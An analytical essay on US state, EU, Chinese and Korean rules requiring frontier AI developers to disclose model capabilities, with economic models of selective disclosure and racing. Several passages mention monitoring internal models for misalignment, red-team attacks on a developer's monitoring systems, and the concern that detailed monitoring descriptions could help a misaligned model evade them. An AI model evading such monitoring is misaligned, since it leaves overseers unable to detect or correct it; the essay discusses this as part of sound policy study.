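An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a history of the bill. Legislators dropped both requirements. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that compares state bills with international rules, this was part of a wider pattern in which the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing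 industry practice became law.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends the modest approach in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His argument is persuasive for the choice of tests, since OpenAI dropped three older hacking evaluations when it assessed Astra. It is weaker for basic facts about how a company ran a test, because a rule requiring developers to state their computing budget and number of attempts would still make sense after any particular benchmark had become too easy.

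### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees are among the few people who can tell whether a developer's report is honest. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause for their belief and report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The protection does not cover reports to journalists. An engineer who trains models but has none of these responsibilities must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct and so might not protect someone who reported a danger when no law or rule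 had been broken.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

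Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the Act. They increase with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a company that expected an honest report to delay a major release might still find the fine cheaper than the delay.

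### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions and size tests almost word for word and requires nearly the same framework and transparency report. One small difference is that New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject.

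New York gives its regulator more power than California does. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and developers need its agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could, without a new law, ask developers how they run their tests. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened.

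Large developers in New York must also file a statement that names their major owners and contact people, and renew it at least every two years. The state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California keeps no such list, so outsiders have to work out whether SB 53 covers a company from its revenue and its training compute, which is often unpublished. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

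Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the act closely follows the other two laws. Starting in January 2027, companies must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers, and starting in January 2028, they must also publish a framework and undergo audits. Companies have 72 hours to report incidents, as in New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

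*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no US jurisdiction other than Illinois requires independent audits of AI safety practices. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315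 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

An auditor with this access could discover that a company had skipped a test or left a bad result out of its summary. But the audits check whether companies meet their "own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its special rules apply above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model,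 reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Before putting a model on the EU market, a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a confidential Model Report. The report describes the model's capabilities, gives the evaluation results and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would help officials see, for instance, whether a model had failed a biology question or refused to answer it. California requires nothing comparable. But the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the European public may learn less than Californians.

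The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance by other means. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

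| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework and transparency report | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; report by release | $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default | $1 million per violation |
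| California, SB 53 | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of owners and contacts | The public; Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
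| Illinois (from 2027 and 2028) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and an independent audit | The public; state emergency agency; attorney general | Incidents within 72 hours; audits yearly | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; signatories for the Model Report | Model Report and serious incidents | AI Office | Report before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

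### The position in Washington

No federal law requires developers to report what their models can do. President Biden's executive order required such reports for about 15 months. Developers had to report the results of red-team tests, their plans for training runs, and how they protected model weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

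Trump has also tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 he told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, though Congress can override them and courts can strike them down. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. It is unclear how much this exception will matter, but many frontier developers want government business.

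The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of it.

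Members of Congress have proposed more ambitious rules, none of which is law. The news site Transformer compares the main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Either measure would let officials act on a capability before the public could use it, a power SB 53 does not give them. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

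### China and South Korea

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a provider to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government before releasing a service, such as a public chatbot, that could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses on illegal or politically sensitive content and on training data. The measures do not require developers to report whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon.

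South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The submission mainly covers risk management, so a company could probably satisfy the requirement while disclosing little about particular capabilities. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

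### Who falls outside

A compute threshold misses capable models trained with little compute. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Newer Chinese models may well be larger. Still, a company that trained a strong model this efficiently could choose not to disclose the model's hacking ability without breaking any of the three state laws.

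The laws also mostly do not cover firms that adapt other companies' models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a small firm that took an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, and trained it further to write malware would not normally qualify. The original developer might have tested the model honestly and still not know what it could do after this extra training.

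The laws are hard to enforce against open-weight developers abroad, even if their models are large enough to be covered. SB 53 does not exempt these developers, and New York's law applies to any frontier model "operating" in the state, which seems to include one running on a server in Manhattan. But the attorney general would have to collect the penalty from a company that might have no staff or money in the United States. The companies that are hardest to compel also tend to have disclosed the least voluntarily, like the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments that were missing from METR's list of frameworks.

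Lowering the thresholds would bring in more of these models along with many harmless ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden relatively benign models with unnecessary rules. California's legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies, but acknowledged in the Act that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must favour tests that outsiders can verify, which may be difficult for compute because companies often don't publish how much they used.

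### What a report on internal deployment should contain

California and New York both require summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither specifies what information about the models a summary should include. The EU's Code requires a Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models, but is hardly more specific. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to specify what companies should report. It covers models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. It includes models that customers can also use, because a model sold to the public can still do harm if it has access to its successor's training code.

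They recommend four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models are related to public ones, how far they surpass them in areas such as hacking, how they score on a few relevant benchmarks, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** what the models work on, whether they run for minutes or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
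- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and how the models score on tests of misalignment.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and what it will do if a model behaves in a worrying way.

Benchmark scores alone would give a regulator little information about the danger. A weaker model that rewrites training code for days without review could be riskier than a stronger one whose changes are all checked by an expert. If a company cannot answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training process humans review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

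Companies have commercial reasons to object. Reporting a jump in the computing power devoted to internal models could reveal a new project long before release and prompt rivals to speed up their own work. A detailed account of how models help with research could give away valuable methods, and a description of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Running difficult benchmarks regularly also takes staff and computing power. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish general summaries, delay disclosing sensitive facts, and give the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. Anthropic has already disclosed a fair amount about Mythos, including that it tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company and that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

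Confidentiality helps less when a company fears embarrassment, because a company with poor safeguards has reason to hide them from a regulator too. Charnock and colleagues accept that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from looking hard for problems. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their reports create a written record that others can later check. This seems optimistic for internal deployment. The public can read a company's framework but not its confidential summaries, and a regulator that sees only a summary has little to check it against.

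They do recognize that nobody can verify such a report without access to the models and the systems around them, and a few outsiders have begun to get that access. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. One METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises depended on the companies' consent. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

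## What economic theory predicts firms will reveal

The laws largely let developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and listed companies. They began by showing that, under certain conditions, a firm will disclose everything it knows about its product, including the bad news, even if no law requires it. They call this result unravelling. The conditions rarely all hold, and economists have since worked out what firms hide when one fails.

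### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have promised more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

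The same thing can happen with dangerous capabilities. Suppose that a model's hazard level runs from 1 (nearly harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), that all five levels are equally likely, and that each developer knows its own model's level and wants outsiders to think it is low. If every developer stays silent, outsiders assume the average, 3. Models at levels 1 and 2 then look more dangerous than they are, so their developers disclose. The average among the remaining models is 4, so developers at level 3 disclose as well. That raises the average to 4.5, so developers at level 4 also disclose. Only developers at level 5 stay silent, and outsiders can infer their level from their silence.

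Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them. The buyer treats any missing data as unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reports everything. If AI companies faced buyers this skeptical, California could keep SB 53's ban on misleading statements and drop its requirement to publish transparency reports, because companies would publish the same information anyway.

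The argument depends on three main premises:

- Outsiders can verify what the firm discloses.
- Disclosure costs the firm nothing.
- Everyone knows that the firm has the evidence.

Grossman acknowledged that many claims cannot be verified. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, an outsider can in principle check a developer's score on a fixed set of questions, but only by rerunning the test on the same model with the same tools and computing budget. A claim that the model poses no serious biological risk is much harder to check.

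Grossman suggested warranties for quality that nobody can verify directly. A carmaker can't prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers will be suspicious of a carmaker that offers less than full cover. An AI developer could accept liability for any harm its model causes. This would work better for small harms than for catastrophic ones, since few companies could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and if attackers used a model to cause it, it might be hard to prove which one.

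Milgrom also noted that verifiability is a demanding assumption, because the buyer must be able to check both the salesman's data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a second version of his model, the buyer has time to absorb only a few results, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100, and publishes the best five. The published scores will average about 86, although the true average is 50. A reader who knows that the developer ran 20 tests can allow for this, but one who thinks it ran only five will be badly misled.

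Readers also have to know what might be missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) found that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a product's harmful effects when more of its customers don't know such effects are possible. A customer who has never heard that a model might sabotage its developer's research won't notice if a system card doesn't mention sabotage.

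### When disclosure is costly

A developer may have to pay for outside validation, remove sensitive details from a report, or reveal something that helps its rivals. Robert Verrecchia analysed such costs in 1983. In his model, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains, a firm discloses only if its value, x, reaches a threshold, T, given by

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T],

where c is the cost of disclosure and the right-hand side is the average value of the firms that stay silent. At the threshold, a firm does equally well by disclosing and paying the cost or by letting outsiders take it for an average silent firm. If values are evenly spread, the silent firms occupy a range twice as wide as the cost.

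In the hazard example, suppose that disclosing hurts a developer as much as looking 1.25 levels more dangerous. If all developers start out silent, those at level 1 disclose first, followed by those at level 2. Outsiders then assume that a silent developer is at level 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5. Disclosing would leave a developer at level 3 as badly off as if it looked like level 4.25, so it stays silent, and three levels remain hidden instead of one. In a second equilibrium, developers at level 3 also disclose because everyone expects them to, but developers at levels 3, 4 and 5 are all worse off than in the first.

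Disclosure costs can lead firms to withhold good news as well as bad. If rivals respond to impressive results by competing harder, the firms with the best results may have the most to lose by publishing them. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms, in some equilibria, disclose only moderate results and withhold both extremes. Costs may also only delay disclosure. Zhu points out in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the competitive cost of publishing a result may fall with time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. A developer might safely publish in September a finding that would have helped rivals in March.

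However, a disclosure cost does not always stop unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that firms may still disclose everything if very bad outcomes are common enough, because outsiders then take silence as a very bad sign. If outsiders suspected that a silent developer was hiding a catastrophic model, most developers would have a reason to disclose, even at some expense.

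Bertomeu and colleagues also applied their model to company earnings forecasts, many of which contained bad news. This pattern can be explained by disclosure costs that vary between firms and that outsiders cannot observe, but not by a single fixed cost. Smith adds that managers may disclose bad news to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's voluntary notice about Astra's hacking ability fits these explanations better than the simple model, in which the firms with the worst news stay silent.

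### When outsiders don't know what the firm knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would not affect their firms' future earnings. One answer is that shareholders may not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Shareholders then can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or has nothing to report.

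Suppose that half of all developers have no test result. Of 100 developers, 50 have never run the test, and ten are at each of the five hazard levels. If levels 4 and 5 stay silent, there are 70 silent developers, and their average hazard is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) / 70 ≈ 3.4.

A developer at level 3 still discloses, because outsiders assume a silent developer is at level 3.4, which is worse. Developers at levels 4 and 5 do better by staying silent. The most dangerous models then look only slightly worse than average, and developers that haven't tested look worse than they should. If only one developer in ten were untested, outsiders would assume a silent developer was at about 4.3, and only developers at level 5 would withhold their results.

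A firm can also hide a bad result if its tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's tests sometimes fail to give an answer. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means that the product is poor or that the test failed. AI developers have plenty of opportunities to do the same, since a model may refuse many of the questions or the test may be misconfigured.

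Safety frameworks make this kind of hiding harder. When a company publicly promises to test every major model for biological risks, outsiders can assume it has results, and a system card that omitted them would look suspicious. SB 53 may therefore help just by requiring large developers to describe how they test. This works less well for models used only in-house and for risks that a company's framework doesn't cover, such as hacking in Anthropic's.

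### The incentive not to test

The analysis so far takes as given whether a firm has evidence. In practice, a firm can choose whether to look for it, and disclosure rules affect that choice.

In the example with 50 untested developers, a developer that runs the test can disclose a result of 1, 2 or 3 and stay silent about a 4 or 5. On average, outsiders will put its hazard at about 2.6, compared with 3.4 if it doesn't test. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it is cheap enough. Suppose instead that a law requires developers to publish every result they have. Silence would then mean that a developer had not tested, so outsiders would assume a hazard of 3. A developer that did test would also be rated 3 on average. It would pay for the test and gain nothing in reputation, because it could no longer hide a bad result.

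A duty to disclose can therefore reduce testing unless it comes with a duty to test. SB 53 only partly imposes a duty to test, because it holds large developers to the tests they have promised but doesn't prescribe any. A developer that expected an awkward result could remove the test from its framework first. Developers still have reasons to test besides reputation, since they want to avoid disasters and some customers won't buy a model without evidence that it is safe.

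What firms reveal also depends on whether outsiders can see that they have tested. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) analyses a firm that can design its own tests and choose whether to disclose the results. The firm would like to commit to learning nothing, but if it can test secretly and cheaply, it does so in the hope of good news, and its audience benefits. If testing costs too much, the firm doesn't test. A rule that revealed which firms had tested, without requiring them to test, could therefore backfire by making it easier for a firm to prove that it had not.

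A firm may also do more research if its audience suspects it of publishing selectively. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which a firm privately chooses how much costly research to do and may do extra to compensate for this suspicion.

A developer can avoid learning what its model can do by skipping a test or by stopping it early. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped testing before Astra's browser attack succeeded and truthfully reported a low score. If a high rating would oblige a developer to halt development, an extra day of testing can cost it far more than the computing time.

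### Several audiences at once

In the simplest economic models of disclosure, a firm has one audience, and everyone agrees which results are good. AI developers have several audiences. Investors and customers reward high ability, regulators react to hazard, and rivals learn from both. A single result about hacking ability can please one audience and alarm another. If an AI model can find unknown flaws in a browser, a security company may pay for access to it, a regulator may want to delay its release, and a rival may conclude that it has fallen behind.

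Unravelling can fail in such a market even if disclosure is free. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) studies products with several attributes and buyers with different tastes. It finds that under some patterns of taste, a firm may choose not to reveal its quality whether that quality is high or low, so buyers can't infer low quality from silence.

A firm's incentive to disclose depends partly on how rivals would respond. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors, such as progress on a technology they can't match, from news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a type of product they all sell. A firm has good reason to publish the first kind and withhold the second. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, a company also has less reason for secrecy if a competitor will probably enter its market anyway. By the same logic, if AI companies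 are already developing models as fast as they can, a disclosure would do little to speed up rivals.

However, what firms prefer to reveal depends heavily on how they compete. In a 1993 model by Darrough, two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce prefer to keep information about demand secret but to reveal their costs. If the same firms compete on price, they prefer the reverse. Smith concludes that predictions about competitive costs are so sensitive to assumptions that they are difficult to test.

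With that caution, the argument suggests roughly the following pattern for AI.

| Type of result | Who reacts | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, such as coding or mathematics | Customers and investors reward a high score | Overstated, through heavy elicitation and a choice of the best results |
| Help with biological weapons | Regulators react, and few legitimate customers will pay for it | Understated, through light elicitation or a lenient reading of the evidence |
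| Hacking ability | Security customers reward it, regulators react, and rivals learn from it | Either direction, depending on which audience matters most |
| Strength of safeguards | Regulators and cautious customers are reassured | Overstated |
| Progress of unreleased models | Investors reward it, and rivals may speed up or give up | Hidden if rivals could catch up, advertised if they could not |

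A developer can produce any of these distortions without lying. It can give a model many attempts at a coding problem and one attempt at a biology question, then report both scores accurately. Readers who understand the incentives can adjust for some of this, but they can't tell how much to adjust without knowing how the developer ran each test.

OpenAI's conduct with Astra only partly fits the table. It counted refusals as successes on a biology test, which made the model look more dangerous, whereas the table predicts a lenient reading. Its willingness to call Astra's hacking ability Critical is harder to interpret, because the rating could have impressed customers as well as alarmed regulators.

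### When a warning speeds up a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies the theory to AI. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which prompted the paper, warned defenders about a dangerous capability but also showed competitors what the company had built. Ding asks when a laboratory would still issue such a warning, and whether the warning would make everyone safer.

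The model has two laboratories, A and B, and a group of defenders.

1. A finishes a safety evaluation. It learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a hazard, how advanced its research is, and what reporting the hazard would cost.
2. If A has such evidence, it chooses between a public warning and silence. A warning proves that the hazard exists but doesn't directly reveal how advanced A is.
3. After a warning, defenders automatically take precautions, such as patching software.
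4. B sees whether A has issued a warning. It then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a hazard. Advanced laboratories account for 70% of the evaluations that find one but only 10% of those that find none, so a warning from laboratory A suggests that it is probably ahead.

A receives a return of 4 for reporting, in arbitrary units. This includes its benefit from the defenders' precautions and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The cost of reporting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12. If B accelerates, A loses 3 when A is advanced and 1 when it is not, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

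Catching up is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Accelerating lowers B's payoff by 3, or by 6 if a hazard is confirmed, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident that would hurt B too. After a warning, B therefore gains 4 by accelerating if A is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't, so accelerating is worthwhile only if B is at least 60% sure that A is advanced.

B would not stick to a rule of always accelerating after a warning, or of never doing so. If B never accelerated, a third of laboratories with evidence would report it, whether advanced or not. B would then be 70% sure that a laboratory issuing a warning was advanced, and would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, only 8% of advanced laboratories would report, compared with 25% of the others. The chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would fall to 44%, and B would no longer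 want to accelerate.

In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61% of warnings. Among laboratories that hold hazard evidence, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others report it. A warning is then exactly 60% likely to come from an advanced laboratory, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating. Most of the silence comes from the cost of reporting, since two thirds of these laboratories would stay silent even if B never reacted. The prospect of B accelerating lowers the reporting rate further, from 33% to 18% among advanced laboratories and to 28% among the rest.

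### Larger rewards and confidential channels

In Ding's model, a government that pays laboratories more for warnings gets more of them, but each one is more likely to provoke B into accelerating. The larger reward persuades more laboratories to report, including advanced ones, which gives B more reason to accelerate when it sees a warning. B then accelerates more often, which deters advanced laboratories from reporting until the balance is restored.

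The table shows the change in accident risk, in percentage points, relative to a world in which nobody can issue warnings. The average risk in that world is 3.6%.

| A's return from reporting | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | Public warnings after which B accelerates | Change in accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (the safest level) | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
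| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

A modest reward makes the world safer, but a return above 4.95 does more harm than having no warnings. An official might not notice the problem because only B's behaviour changes as long as B's response remains uncertain, which it does up to a return of 6.6. Over that range, the warnings stay accurate and 60% of them still come from advanced laboratories.

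Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in this model. A also suffers from accidents, so it will accept the burden of a warning and the loss from B's pursuit only if the precautions help it more than the added danger hurts it. This result fails if a warning protects mainly A's own customers while B's acceleration endangers everyone else. When the return from warning is so small, there is also a second equilibrium in which nobody reports, because each laboratory expects B to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding rules this out with a standard argument about what B should believe on seeing an unexpected warning, but real companies might not reason that way.

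A confidential channel works much better than a larger reward. Suppose that A can also report to defenders without B finding out. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so its return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory will accept that lower return if a public warning has more than an 8% chance of making B accelerate. If B accelerated more often than that, only laboratories that were not ahead would warn publicly, and B would have no reason to react. B therefore accelerates after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, more laboratories report, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

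The Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't provide this kind of channel, because the companies that receive its reports are the competitors. The government coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose comes closer, but it would have to leave rival developers out of the defenders it informs, at least until the danger of provoking them had passed.

On Ding's numbers, if a law forced every laboratory to publish its hazard findings, each publication would leave B 70% sure that A was advanced, and B would always accelerate. Accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Compulsory reporting through the confidential channel would lower it by 0.4 points, a larger reduction than under any arrangement in the table.

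### How far to trust the model

Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, and small changes to them can reverse the results. If advanced laboratories accounted for 55% of hazard findings instead of 70%, B would never be sure enough to accelerate, and the problem would disappear. The warning about rewards also depends on B's acceleration raising accident risk by more (4 points in the example) than the defenders' precautions lower it (3 points), and nobody knows whether this is true of AI.

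The model also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about performance, but real warnings often include such information. OpenAI's system card for Astra included benchmark scores alongside the evidence of danger, and Ding notes that Anthropic's Mythos announcement did the same. If B could learn from a warning exactly how advanced A was, B would accelerate after every warning from an advanced laboratory and ignore warnings from the others. Then 8% of advanced laboratories would report, compared with 33% of the others, assuming a return of 4. That gap is wider than in Ding's version, so the assumption probably makes the model understate how much the leading companies hold back.

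A more serious problem is that Ding assumes B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large, news of it would discourage B rather than provoke it, and advanced laboratories would have an extra reason to publish. The model also starts after A has run its evaluation, so it leaves out the incentive not to test. A laboratory that feared provoking its rivals could avoid the dilemma by not testing for the hazard.

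Some evidence suggests that AI companies react to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour about research, not to a safety warning, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its strength.

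### When secrecy speeds up a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which hiding progress is the danger. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster occurs, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

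If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold can keep pace with safety. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The boundaries depend on how much the firms gain from progress. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Of the two outcomes, only racing is possible below a hazard rate of 0.5, both are possible from 0.5 to 1, and only keeping pace with safety is possible above 1.

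Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's latest work stays hidden for a fixed period, until it deploys the model. A firm that has been going slowly can then speed up and build a lead before its rival finds out. The firms can't sustain restraint in the low-risk range, however short the delay, but they can in the high-risk range, however long it is. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a race in which each firm would stop only if the other did. If the firms can't monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition.

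This model is as theoretical as Ding's, but the two disagree less than they seem to. In both, a firm that learns it has fallen behind may speed up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that risk depends only on the most capable model, so a follower can catch up without adding to the danger, while Ding assumes that a follower's haste is itself dangerous. Ding's assumption seems more realistic for hacking, because a second company with the same capability adds another set of model weights to steal and another set of safeguards to defeat. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a disaster that only the most advanced model could cause.

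California's reports on internal use are confidential, so rivals never see them. This secrecy is an advantage in Ding's model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it means the reports can't help two companies trust each other to go slowly, unless a regulator confirms to each that the other is doing so.

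## Why companies say risky systems should be released

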